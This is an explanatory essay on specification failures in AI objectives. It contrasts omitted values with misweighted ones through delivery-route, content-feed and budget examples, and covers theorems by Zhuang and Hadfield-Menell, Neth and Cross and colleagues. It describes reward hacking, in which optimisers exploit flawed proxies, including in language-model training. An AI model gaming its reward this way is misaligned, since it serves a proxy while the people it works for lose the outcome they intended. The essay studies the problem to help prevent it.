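# Omitted Values and Misweighted Values in Specification Failures

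## What is the difference between leaving a value out and giving it the wrong weight?

In a specification failure, an AI system does well on its stated objective but badly at what the people who set that objective want. The stated objective is a *proxy* for what they want, such as a formula, a score or a set of instructions. Their *true objective* is the full set of values they care about, each with its proper importance. Hardly anyone writes that down, so a proxy may leave out a value or give it the wrong weight. These two mistakes are easy to confuse because they can produce exactly the same bad behaviour.

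Take a delivery company that wants software to plan its routes. It cares about speed, cost and safety. Suppose it would pay 50 cents to get a parcel to the door a minute sooner and $50,000 to prevent a crash. Its true objective is then:

value = 0.50 × minutes saved − dollars spent − 50,000 × crashes

The *optimiser* is whatever process searches for plans with a higher score. Much of the research on this subject is set in reinforcement learning, where the score is a number called the reward. The system acts, receives reward, and over many trials shifts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) towards actions that brought more reward. Developers also train language models this way, using rewards that may come from a model that predicts which answers people prefer, another AI acting as judge, or an automatic check such as a software test. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang,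 Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats all three as lossy compressions of what developers want. It defines a reward as misspecified if it fails to preserve the true objective's ranking of outputs.

A slightly wrong ranking may do little harm until an optimizer searches hard for high scores. This problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the original remark about monetary policy in 1975. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces its later history through Keith Hoskin to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who gave it the familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Researchers call it reward hacking when training raises the reward but lowers performance on the true objective. Goodhart's law covers nearly every way a proxy can be wrong, so it doesn't help distinguish one kind of error from another.

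### The two errors

Suppose the route software finds a plan that saves 2,000 minutes a day but burns $200 more in fuel each day and causes one extra crash every twenty days. Under the true objective, the time saved is worth $1,000 a day, the fuel costs $200 and the crashes cost $2,500, so the plan is $1,700 a day worse than the old one. If the programmers left crashes out of the objective, the plan scores +$800 and the software adopts it. If they included crashes but priced them at $500 each, the plan scores +$775 and the software still adopts it.

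The first proxy has an *omitted value* because, if speed and cost stay fixed, the number of crashes has no effect on the score. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) formalizes this as a case where people care about L attributes of the world but the proxy depends on only J of them, with J smaller than L. In its example, the designers of a content feed care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but include only the first two in the score. Community well-being is left out because it is extremely hard to measure, not because anyone forgot it. An earlier paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), noted that such an objective "may implicitly express indifference over other aspects of the environment."

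The second proxy has a *misweighted value*. It does reward fewer crashes, but it trades them against minutes and dollars at the wrong rate. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) lists misweighting as one of three kinds of misspecification and defines it as the case where the proxy and the true reward capture the same desiderata but differ on their relative importance. Both errors can occur in the training of current language models. The scoring rubrics in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) list criteria, each with a weight, so a rubric can omit a criterion or give it the wrong weight.

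The word "relative" matters in that definition because multiplying every term in the company's formula by ten leaves the ranking of plans unchanged. The choice depends on one crash counting for as much as 100,000 minutes. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources*, call the ratio of two weights the trade-off point, and illustrate it with an assistant that books a flight for its owner, Alice. The choices are $1 for nine hours, $2 for five, $6 for two and $9 for one. The nine-hour flight is best if an hour of Alice's time is worth less than 25 cents, the five-hour flight if it is worth between 25 cents and about $1.33, the two-hour flight if it is worth between that and $3, and the one-hour flight if it is worth more. An assistant that values Alice's hour at $4 when she would pay $20 has the weight wrong by a factor of five but still books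 the right flight. With a different set of flights, the same mistake could lead it to book the wrong one.

Weights mean nothing without units, and the weight on "safety" should depend on how much safety differs between the best and worst options. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015) report in *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis* that people adjust poorly for this range, a bias they list as range insensitivity. For language models, the rule about ratios must also cover the penalty that developers usually subtract for drifting away from the original model. Multiplying the reward by ten then changes behaviour, because it changes the reward's ratio to that penalty.

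Published reward functions can get the ratio between values badly wrong. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examines reward functions from research on self-driving cars. It compares a car that stays parked with one that crashes halfway to its destination. Of the nine reward functions that allowed the calculation, seven scored the crash higher. Knox and colleagues also calculated how often a car could crash before each function scored leaving it parked higher than driving it. Even under the most cautious function, driving still scored higher for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards hardly apply. The rest are hard to excuse, though a defender could argue that a heavy crash penalty early in training teaches a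 clumsy learner never to move. Knox and colleagues answer that designers could raise the penalty in stages until it reaches its true value.

### Two errors that look similar

A *spurious term* is something the proxy rewards although nobody values it in itself. The delivery company might add a bonus for motorway driving because motorway routes tend to be fast. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* gives the general form: the reward is α times the true quality plus (1 − α) times a feature that people's ratings happened to favour and that has no intrinsic tie to quality.<br>

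In a small worked example in that paper (2026), training on such a reward lowers the true rate of acceptable answers, even though the reward looked predictive before training. For language models, Wang and colleagues give an authoritative tone and tidy formatting as examples of such features.

Spurious terms are common in the driving rewards too. Knox and colleagues found them in 13 of the 19 publications they surveyed, for instance a penalty for changing lanes, which discourages a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. They also distinguish a spurious term from a real value by its effect on the total. Pursuing a correctly weighted value raises the total even if it reduces other values, but pursuing a spurious term can lower it. Even a small spurious term can have a serious effect. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs a decision problem in which a slight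 reward for reaching a useful intermediate state makes it optimal to stay there forever. The example needs a very large final reward and a very long wait after collecting it, so it proves that the effect is possible but doesn't show how common it is.

*Measurement error* differs from both omission and misweighting because the proxy includes the value at a sensible weight but measures it with an indicator that can be inaccurate. If the company counts crashes from drivers' own reports, a plan that stops drivers from reporting crashes scores as well as one that prevents them. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models the measure as the goal plus a discrepancy. When discrepancies are normally distributed, selecting for high scores does only mild harm. When they follow a power law with a thicker tail, so that extreme discrepancies are more common than extreme values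 of the goal, the options with the very highest scores owe them mostly to error, and among these options, higher scores go with worse results. Measurement error and omission can also occur together in rubrics. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes a judge crediting a criterion that the answer does not meet from a judge correctly applying every criterion on an incomplete list.

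### Is omission only a weight of zero?

In a linear formula, leaving a value out is the same as giving it a weight of zero. An example in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) seems to support treating omission as just another wrong weight. A robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values the three rooms equally, at [1, 1, 1]. If the owner asks only for the attic, the proxy's weights are [1, 0, 0], and it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms together, while the owner prefers the reverse. If the owner asks for the attic and bedroom, the weights are [1, 1, 0]. This proxy still omits the kitchen, but it never ranks two outcomes in the opposite order from the owner.

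Wrong weights behave in much the same way. If the rooms are really worth [1, 1.5, 2] and the robot treats them as equal, its ranking never contradicts the owner's. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the rankings conflict, because the robot prefers the attic and bedroom together, truly worth 2.5, to the kitchen alone. So either error can be harmless or harmful depending on the sizes involved, and the same mathematics covers both.

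One reason to distinguish an omitted value from a misweighted one is that even a tiny weight can stop a plan if the damage is large enough, while a weight of zero never can. If each crash counts as a $500 loss, a plan that gains $800 and adds two crashes a day fails. With no crash term, the plan passes, and it would still pass if it added two hundred crashes a day.

Another difference is whether anyone can see the error or learn it from data. If a formula prices each crash at $500, a safety officer can dispute the figure and an algorithm that infers weights from people's choices can correct it, but if the term is missing, neither has anything to adjust. An online user study in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) examined what happens when people correct a robot over a feature it cannot represent. A robot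 that learned from every correction changed its weights on the features it did have, and so picked up preferences nobody had expressed. An omission can therefore turn into a misweighting. The corrections also fitted the robot's model noticeably badly, so it may be possible to detect an omission from the data, though the poor fit doesn't identify what is missing. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) proposed that robots learn less from input they cannot explain, but it calls this a first step and says the robot should ideally identify the missing feature and add it.

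People also leave out values of their own, and they can hardly misjudge the weight of an objective that has not come to mind. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked MBA students to list what mattered to them in choosing a business school, then showed them a master list of 28 objectives. The 62 students with usable answers marked an average of 13.6 as relevant, and 7.6 of those matched nothing on their own lists. Of these students, 71% had left out at least one of the five objectives they considered most important.

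The repairs differ as well. Decision analysis, which helps people choose between options when they have several goals, treats choosing objectives, choosing measures and setting weights as separate steps. In their review, Montibeller and von Winterfeldt place omission in the first step and advise prompting for more objectives and using groups. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the generation of decision objectives*, found that people listed more objectives when they were given category names, or when they were warned that important ones were missing and challenged to do better. For weights, Montibeller and von Winterfeldt recommend ranking the objectives before assigning numbers and asking people directly about trade-offs. In the delivery example, careful questions about how much a minute is worth would not have added crashes to the formula.

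### The reweighting test

A practical test for telling the two failures apart is whether new weights on the existing terms, with nothing added, could make the intended behaviour optimal. They could for the company that priced crashes at $500. Any price above $16,000 would rule out the dangerous plan, and $50,000 would also lead to the right decision on every other plan.

For the company with no crash term, reweighting can fix a single decision without fixing the omission. Cutting the price of a minute below 10 cents would reject the dangerous plan. Now suppose a second plan has the same 2,000 minutes and the same $200, and no extra crashes. The company wants only the second plan, but no prices on minutes and dollars can separate the two, because they are identical in both. The test should therefore cover a range of situations, since a single case can pass by luck. If the software already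 records crashes and multiplies them by zero, however, the term exists and somebody can change its weight, so the objection from the last section is right.

Changing the weights can usually fix a spurious term, because its weight can be set to zero. It often can't fix measurement error, since no weight on reported crashes distinguishes safe drivers from drivers who don't report their crashes.

A failed test can have another cause. Suppose three plans score as follows on speed and safety: 10 and 0, 0 and 10, 4 and 4. The company wants the third. Whatever share of the weight goes to speed, one of the extreme plans scores at least 5, while the compromise always scores 4. The compromise is efficient, meaning that no other option beats it on one value without losing on another, but no weighted sum selects it, even though the proxy leaves nothing out. *ParetoChat* (2026) gives the standard name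 for such a compromise, "unsupported".

This happens because maximizing a weighted sum is like sliding a flat surface across the set of attainable outcomes until it touches the last point, and a flat surface cannot touch the bottom of a dent. A theorem in *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) shows that if the set has no dents (is convex, in the relevant sense), every efficient compromise is optimal under some choice of weights. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) shows that if the whole frontier curves inward, a weighted sum can select only the extremes at either end. The solution is then to change the shape of the formula. If the company rewards the square root of each score, so that each further unit adds less than the one before, the compromise gets 2 + 2 = 4 and each extreme gets about 3.2.

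Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, argue that this limit affects language models. They trained models for accuracy, brevity and clarity, and adjusted the weights during training rather than keeping them fixed. With each of three training algorithms, at least one of their weight settings beat its fixed-weight counterpart on all three goals. This is decent evidence for adjusting the weights, but weaker evidence that fixed weights fall short because of dents in the frontier. They also report that some goals are quicker to learn than others, and shifting effort away from a goal that has levelled off would help whatever the frontier's shape.

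Comparing the intended behaviour with its rivals helps distinguish an unreachable compromise from a missing value. If a rival does at least as well on every listed term and better on at least one, no formula that rises with those terms will score the intended behaviour higher, so the list or the measurements must be at fault. If no rival does, a different formula might be enough, though a value could still be missing.

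### The problem of grain

This distinction assumes a settled list of values, but the same values can be listed broadly or in detail. Suppose the delivery formula counts crashes between vehicles and ignores injuries to cyclists. Someone who lists "safety" as a single value will say that the formula includes safety but gives it too little weight, while someone who lists cyclists' safety separately will say that the formula omits it.

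How finely a list divides objectives can affect both how many seem to be missing and how much weight they receive. Bond and colleagues let students match one broad entry of their own to several items on the master list. This is fair, but it makes the count of forgotten objectives depend partly on how finely the master list was divided. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, studied how weights change when an objective is divided into more detailed ones, and experiments of this kind suggest that splitting an objective increases its total weight. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, warn that the averages behind such findings do not describe individuals. Still, a designer who splits "safety" into five parts to make sure nothing is missing may end up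 giving safety as a whole too much weight.

A workable rule is to list two values separately if the optimiser can change one without changing the other. If route-planning software can find routes that endanger cyclists while vehicle crashes stay level, cyclist safety needs its own entry, and leaving it out is an omission. If the two harms always rise and fall together, one entry covers both, and only its weight can be wrong. How finely to divide the values therefore depends on the optimiser as well as on the people who hold them, and a list that was detailed enough for a weak route planner may be too coarse for a stronger one.

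## How much can each error cost in theory?

In theory, omitting a value or misweighting one can lose almost everything or nothing at all. The loss often depends less on the size of the mistake than on how quickly the returns on each value diminish as the system pursues it, and how low a neglected value can fall. A single budget split between two values is enough to show both effects.

### One budget, two values

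Suppose the delivery company has $1 million to divide between speed and safety, and cares about the two equally. Both have logarithmic returns, which means that every doubling of spending adds the same amount. Going from $1,000 to $2,000 on safety helps as much as going from $100,000 to $200,000. If x is the share of the budget that goes to speed and y the share that goes to safety, so that x + y = 1, then

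true value = ½ ln x + ½ ln y

and the best split is half and half.

Now the company gives its planning software a proxy of the same form, but with weight w on speed and 1 − w on safety. The software moves money to wherever the next dollar raises the proxy more. The proxy rises at a rate of w/x for money added to speed and (1 − w)/y for money added to safety. These rates are equal when x = w and y = 1 − w, so the software spends in proportion to the proxy's weights. If speed has 90% of the weight, it gets 90% of the money.

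Gamblers face the same problem. *Deep Gamblers* (2019), a paper about classifiers that may decline to answer, includes a proof about a bettor who wants money to grow as fast as possible over many horse races. The best policy is to stake on each horse a share of the money equal to its chance of winning. A bettor who stakes the shares b when the true chances are p gives up growth of exactly

D(p‖b) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / bᵢ)

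This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of proportions is from another. Replacing the chances with the company's true weights and the stakes with the proxy's weights gives the company's loss.

The loss is easier to understand in money than in units of logarithmic value. A budget 2√(w(1 − w)) times the original, split correctly, would do as much good as the full budget split badly, so the bad split wastes the difference.

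| Proxy weights on speed and safety | Share of the budget wasted |
|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 0% |
| 2/3 and 1/3 | 5.7% |
| 10/11 and 1/11 | 43% |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 80% |
| 0.999999 and 0.000001 | 99.8% |
| 1 and 0 | 100% |

Making speed count for twice as much as safety does little harm, because near the best split a dollar does about as much good spent on safety as on speed. A tenfold error does a lot of harm. If safety gets only a millionth of the weight, the result is about as bad as leaving it out, because the software spends $1 on safety and $999,999 on speed.

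So the amount of wasted money does not jump between a tiny weight and none. The true value, however, falls without limit as the weight on safety approaches zero, and the loss is infinite only at zero. A tiny weight rules out the plan that spends nothing on safety, but here the plan that replaces it is hardly better.

### When returns don't diminish

With linear returns, each dollar buys as much as the last. Suppose a dollar spent on safety is worth ten times a dollar spent on speed, so that true value = x + 10y, where x is spending on speed and y is spending on safety. With a budget of one dollar, the best plan puts everything into safety and scores 10. If the proxy is x + 0.9y, the software puts everything into speed and the true value is 1, a loss of 90%. A proxy that leaves safety out leads to the same plan and the same loss.

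Economists call this a *corner solution*, an optimum that puts everything into one value and nothing into another. It means that a small change in a weight can cause a large jump in the loss. A proxy that weights safety at 1.1 when it should be 10 is wrong by a factor of about nine, but the company loses nothing because safety still gets every dollar. If the weight falls from 1.1 to 0.9, safety gets no money and the company loses 90% of the achievable value.

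Omission can be harmless here as well. If speed and safety are equally important and returns are linear, every split of the budget is worth the same, so a proxy that ignores safety loses no value. Under logarithmic returns, the same omission wasted the whole budget.

The linear case has the same structure as ordinary reinforcement learning, where a policy's expected reward depends linearly on how often it takes each action in each state. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that the achievable frequencies form a convex polytope (a solid with flat faces), and that finding the best policy means maximizing a linear function over it. Some corner of the polytope is always optimal. The two-value budget has only two corners, but a realistic problem can have a vast number, many of them sensible compromises between values. As the weights move further from the true ones, the best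 policy can shift from one corner to the next in small steps, so misweighting need not cause a 90% drop.

### Why optimization drains an omitted value

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell generalized the case for worrying about omission. Their model represents the state of the world as a list of numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L), one for each of the L attributes that people care about. The true value U(s) is continuous and rises with every attribute. Increasing any attribute uses some of a shared resource, such as money or users' attention. A state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is continuous and also rises with every attribute. Each attribute also has a floor bᵢ, below which it cannot fall.

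The proxy leaves out at least one attribute and rises with each of the others. The optimiser can take any path through feasible states, as long as it eventually maximises the proxy.

Theorem 1 shows that if this process settles at some state, every omitted attribute is at its floor there. To prove this, suppose the process settled with an omitted attribute, such as safety, still above its floor. Lowering safety a little wouldn't change the proxy, which doesn't include safety, but it would reduce C and free some of the resource. Using that resource to increase speed would raise the proxy, so the proxy wasn't yet at its maximum.

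Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this result unsurprising and add that it may not even be bad, since the floor might be a perfectly good place for a minor attribute to be. Theorem 2 says when it is bad. Choose any level of true value u, however low, and call a state acceptable if its true value is at least u. The theorem's condition is that, for every u, the set

{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

is compact, ignoring the floors for the moment. Compact here means closed and bounded. *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), the supplement to their paper, offers a loose reading: if you change the world too much in any direction, the result is "either infeasible or undesirable."

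If the condition holds, then for any incomplete proxy, any omitted attribute and any value u, however low, there is a level B such that full optimization brings true value down to u or lower whenever the attribute's floor lies below B. The potential loss therefore has no limit. Conversely, if the condition fails, an optimizer can push at least one incomplete proxy to its maximum while true value keeps returning to a tolerable level.

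The proof uses the same swap. Compactness guarantees that one of the feasible, acceptable states has the highest proxy score. Lowering safety a little in that state, and using what this frees to increase speed, gives a new state with an even higher score. The new state is feasible as long as safety had room to fall, which is why the theorem needs a low floor. It can't be acceptable, because it scores higher than every state that is both feasible and acceptable. The highest proxy scores therefore lie outside the acceptable set, and an optimiser that gets close enough to the maximum has to leave that set. Without compactness, there might be no highest-scoring acceptable state, because the proxy could rise forever without true value dropping below u.

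The logarithmic budget is an instance of this theorem. Take the attributes to be s₁ = ln x and s₂ = ln y instead of the amounts of money. Then

U = ½s₁ + ½s₂ and C = e^s₁ + e^s₂ − 1

Neither attribute can be above 0, since neither can get more than the whole budget. If U must be at least u, neither can be below 2u. The states that meet this requirement therefore fit inside a box, and the set of them is compact for every u. Also, ln y has no lower bound as y approaches zero. The theorem then predicts an unlimited loss from omitting safety, matching the last row of the table.

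A spending floor limits how much an omission can waste. Suppose the law makes the company spend at least 1% of the budget on safety. Software that ignores safety will spend exactly 1% on it and waste 80% of the budget, the same as if the proxy had included safety with a weight of 0.01. For the omission to waste 99% of the budget, the legal minimum would have to be about $25 out of the million.

What kinds of problem satisfy the compactness condition? Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point to diminishing returns and rising costs. They define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as

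(∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ)

which is the true value gained for each unit of the resource spent on it. They prove that the condition holds if every attribute's sensitivity never rises as the attribute grows and eventually tends to zero, given two technical assumptions: U and C are each a sum of separate terms, and extra units of an attribute never become almost free. This is the situation in which people want some of everything, so it is also the one where neglecting something hurts most.

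In the linear example, the condition fails because sensitivities are constant at 1 for speed and 10 for safety, so moving money from speed to safety always raises true value. This shows only that some incomplete proxies, such as one that leaves out speed, are harmless. Suppose safety could fall to −M, freeing M more for speed. A proxy that leaves out safety would then bring true value to (1 + M) − 10M = 1 − 9M, which has no lower limit as M grows. The proxy that gives safety a weight of 0.9 would give the same result.

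### The content feed worked through

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their result with the content feed whose designers leave out diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of the four attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100. In the simulation, the feed starts with high diversity and well-being. Optimizing the proxy raises true value at first, but the gain levels off and then turns into a loss, whichever two attributes the proxy contains.

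If attributes cannot fall below zero and the proxy is a weighted sum, the optimiser sets each attribute to 10 times its weight divided by the square root of the sum of squared weights. With four equal weights, each attribute is 5 and the total is 20, the best possible.

| Proxy | True value at the optimum |
|---|---|
| All four, equal weights | 20.0 |
| All four, one weight halved | 19.4 |
| All four, one weight doubled | 18.9 |
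| All four, one weight tripled | 17.3 |
| One value omitted | 17.3 |
| Two values omitted | 14.1 |
| All four, one weight ten times too large | 12.8 |
| Three values omitted | 10.0 |

Tripling one weight lowers the total exactly as much as omitting a value, and multiplying one by ten lowers it more than omitting two. Since only the ratios between weights matter, giving advertising revenue ten times its proper weight has the same effect as cutting the other three weights to a tenth. Revenue ends up at about 9.9 and each of the other three values at about 1. As revenue's weight grows further, the total approaches 10, which is the total for a proxy that contains only revenue.

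When only one value is affected, omission is still worse. Cutting the weight on well-being to a tenth leaves a total of 17.9, and removing it leaves 17.3. Gross misweighting does more damage than omission in this example because one inflated weight leaves too little for three other values. Such a mistake is plausible, since some of the driving rewards were far off in how they weighted crashes against progress.

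The feed illustrates Theorem 1 better than Theorem 2. Because the limit is on squares, an attribute at −5 uses as much of the resource as one at +5, so the optimiser gains nothing by pushing any attribute below zero. (This breaks the assumption that C rises with every attribute, which holds only from zero upwards.) The omitted values fall to zero, but the loss can't exceed half the best total. Whether users end up worse off than before also depends on the feed's starting total. With two values omitted, a feed that began at 17 gets worse, and one that began at 13 improves slightly.

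### When omission makes things worse than before

Dependence on the starting point is one of the objections that Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, raises against the compactness condition. His example has two attributes, happiness x and beauty y, both with a floor of zero. True value is x + y, and the limit is

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

This is the logarithmic budget again in other units. There are 20 dollars to split between happiness and beauty, at least one dollar must go to each, and each value equals the base-2 logarithm of the money spent on it. The best split is 10 dollars each, for a total of about 6.64. If the proxy contains only happiness, the optimiser spends 19 dollars on it and 1 on beauty, for a total of about 4.25.

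Optimizing the proxy lowers the total from 6 to 4.25 if we start from x = 3 and y = 3, but raises it from 4 to 4.25 if we start from x = 2 and y = 2. Compactness holds in both cases, so it doesn't determine whether optimizing the proxy will do harm. Theorem 2 shows only that it would do harm if beauty could fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell state this condition plainly in the theorem, and they list the low floor as one of their paper's two key criteria. The commentary in the 2020 supplement named only compactness.

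Neth also objects that compactness rules out too much, because it excludes every true value function that has a lower limit. Suppose you pass x + y through the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which maps every number to one between 0 and 1 without changing the order. The ranking of states stays the same, so the optimiser goes to the same bad corner. But compactness now fails, because every state has a value above zero and the feasible states, without their floors, extend downwards without limit. It would be strange if the danger of leaving out beauty depended on which of two equivalent scales someone used for the total.

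He proposes two conditions in its place. *Minimal Balance* holds if every feasible state that maximizes true value has at least one omitted attribute above its floor. By Theorem 1, a process that settles ends with all omitted attributes at their floors, so it can't end at the best state. *Actual Balance*, which is more demanding, holds if some omitted attribute is above its floor today and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's. In that case, optimizing the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing. In the happiness example, Minimal Balance holds from any starting point, while Actual Balance holds from (3, 3) but not from (2, 2).

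Neth measures the damage in two ways. The *ideal proxy loss* is the best achievable true value minus the true value at the proxy's optimum, here 6.64 − 4.25 = 2.39. The *actual proxy loss* is the true value of the status quo minus the true value at the proxy's optimum. It is 1.75 starting from (3, 3) and −0.25, a small gain, starting from (2, 2). If finding and measuring the missing values would reduce true value by more than the ideal loss of 2.39, it is better to use the incomplete proxy.

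An omission can also cause no loss under diminishing returns. Neth changes the limit to 2^(x+3) + 2^y ≤ 20, so that every level of x uses eight times as many resources, and gives y twice the weight of x. The best feasible state then has x at its minimum, so optimizing a proxy that omits x loses nothing, even though people care about x. Compactness holds in this example, but Minimal Balance fails.

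Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion. It assumes that running some value down to its minimum would make things worse than they are now, and the remaining step follows from Theorem 1. But it replaces an abstract condition with a question designers can ask domain experts: if this value fell as low as it can go, could any gain elsewhere make up for it? The answer is probably no for crashes, but it may well be yes for a minor feature of a content feed.

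### Naming every value is not enough

Neth's conditions concern proxies that omit an attribute. He notes that a proxy can also include every attribute and still be too simple. For example, it might add two values without weighting them because nobody knows the right weights. Such a proxy can do just as much harm.

Go back to the logarithmic budget, where speed and safety are equally important. Suppose the company's proxy names both and gets the weights almost right, but treats the returns as linear:

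proxy = 0.51x + 0.49y

The software puts the whole budget into speed. Safety gets nothing, and since true value includes ½ ln y, the loss is infinite, as it would be if the proxy had left safety out. Correcting the weights to 0.50 each would make every split score the same, so the software might divide the budget evenly or might give speed or safety nothing. The proxy lists both values, but it still fails the reweighting test because it doesn't count the first dollar spent on safety as worth more than the last dollar spent on speed.

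A milder version of this could occur in the content feed. If its score were the sum of the squares of the four attributes, with advertising revenue weighted 1% above the rest, everything would go to revenue and the total would be 10, half the best possible.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) turns this worry into a theorem. It extends Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model to *tradeoff proxies*, functions that rise with every attribute people care about but may exchange one for another at the wrong rates. A state is efficient if no attribute can rise without another falling. If the feasible levels of the attributes are bounded, then for any level of true value η below the best possible, unlimited optimization of some tradeoff proxy will drive true value down to η or lower if and only if some efficient state has a true value of η or less.

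Any state that maximizes a proxy that rises with every attribute must be efficient, so if all the efficient states are good, maximizing such a proxy can't lead to a bad one. For the converse, Cross and colleagues show how to build, for any efficient state, a continuous proxy that rises with every attribute and has its only maximum at that state. In their example, an AI system runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals and the customers' satisfaction, with perfect data on each. Some proxy that rises with both is highest when the system serves as many meals as possible and gives up satisfaction entirely.

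The value lost to misweighting depends on the shape of the limits. Cross and colleagues mention the case where people value 2a + b and the system maximizes a + 2b. If a and b share a fixed total of 10, the system puts everything into b, and people get 10 instead of 20, a loss of half. If the limit is a² + b² ≤ 100, the system produces about 4.5 of a and 8.9 of b, and people get 17.9 instead of 22.4, a loss of a fifth.

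Like the theorems on omission, this one applies in the limit of unlimited optimization. Cross and colleagues say they have shown only that bad tradeoff proxies exist, not how often training would produce one. The functions in their proof were constructed specifically for it, and a designer who made an honest attempt at the weights would be unlucky to choose one. Cross and colleagues also find that reaching the worst feasible state, rather than just a bad one, requires an oddly shaped set of possibilities that they don't consider natural.

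Under Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's conditions, *every* incomplete proxy is ruinous if the floor is low enough, whereas under the conditions of Cross and colleagues, *some* complete proxy is ruinous if there is a bad efficient state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model always has such a state, because it is efficient for an omitted value to sit at its floor while the others use up the whole resource. So a complete list doesn't improve the worst case. It does give the designer a chance of doing better, which depends on how well they can set the rates and the shape of the formula.

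A complete list of values also prevents harm that brings no benefit. Maximizing a proxy that rises with every value never selects a plan if another feasible plan is better on one value and equal on the rest. With any positive penalty for crashes, however inaccurate, the delivery company would have chosen the plan with fewer crashes when two plans differed only in crashes.

### Where the assumptions fail

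The theorems on omission assume that values compete for a shared resource, so in the model, lowering any attribute always frees something the optimiser can use elsewhere. In practice, improving one value sometimes improves another. If the routes with the least stop-and-start driving burn less fuel and also have fewer crashes, optimising a proxy that contains only fuel will make deliveries safer. This link may break once the software has exhausted the easy improvements and the remaining fuel savings compete with safety, so it is weaker protection than a safety term in the proxy.

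The theorems also assume that the optimiser pushes the proxy to its maximum. They describe only that end point, not how soon the damage begins or how fast it grows. In the feed simulation, the early stages of optimisation helped. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest keeping omitted attributes steady or updating the proxy as conditions change. Both remedies prevent the optimiser from maximising one fixed proxy without restriction. Neth adds that an optimiser may not have enough control over the world to drive every neglected value to its minimum, though he thinks it unwise to count on this.

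The assumption that values have no floor is the one most likely to fail in ordinary applications. Safety law, contracts and physical limits stop many values from falling very far, and a feed can't become less diverse than one video on repeat. The losses that are unlimited in Theorem 2 then become limited, and the comparison between omission and misweighting depends on numbers like those in the feed table.

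A pessimistic result is possible even when losses are bounded. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider it unclear whether scenarios like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's are easy to avoid. They keep true reward between −1 and 1 and study systems that pursue a fixed objective defined over outcomes. They call a result catastrophic if it falls well short of what a system that knew nothing about the world or its designer's wishes would have achieved, since such a system is useless but mostly harmless. Under their conditions, almost any such objective leads a sufficiently capable system to catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about the true reward. Limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces something valuable. They measure the information in bits,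 without distinguishing bits that identify a forgotten value from bits that correct a weight.

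## What does incentive theory say about unmeasured and badly weighted tasks?

Employers faced this problem long before AI developers did, because they reward people on measures that leave out part of the job or count part of it too heavily. Economists who study such contracts have worked out how much an employer loses by using a bad measure, and when it would do better to pay a flat wage.

In *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975), the management scholar Steven Kerr described an insurance company that judged its claims staff by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers rarely complain about being paid too much, so the score omitted overpayments and staff learned to pay doubtful claims. Kerr also described universities that hope for good teaching but promote people for research. Teaching is an omitted value if the promotion committee ignores it, and a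 misweighted one if the committee gives it only token weight. Spurious terms can cause the same problem. *Performance Measurement in Multi-Task Agencies* (Thiele, 2007) repeats the story that AT&T rewarded software engineers for the number of lines they wrote and got needlessly long programs.

### When nobody can measure one of the tasks

Kerr's cases don't tell an employer what to do if the neglected task is impossible to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, gave what became the standard answer. In their main example, a school wants teachers to teach both basic skills, which appear in test scores, and creative thinking, which doesn't. It pays a fixed wage plus a bonus at rate α on test scores. The best bonus maximises the value of the teaching, minus the teacher's cost of effort, minus the cost of exposing the teacher to luck in the scores. It works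 out as

α = (B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂) ÷ (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ is the value of a little more effort on basic skills, and B₂ is the value of a little more effort on creative thinking. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task becomes more tiring as the teacher does more of it, and C₁₂ measures how much more tiring each becomes when the teacher does more of the other. The teacher's dislike of risk is r, and σ² is the amount of luck in the scores.

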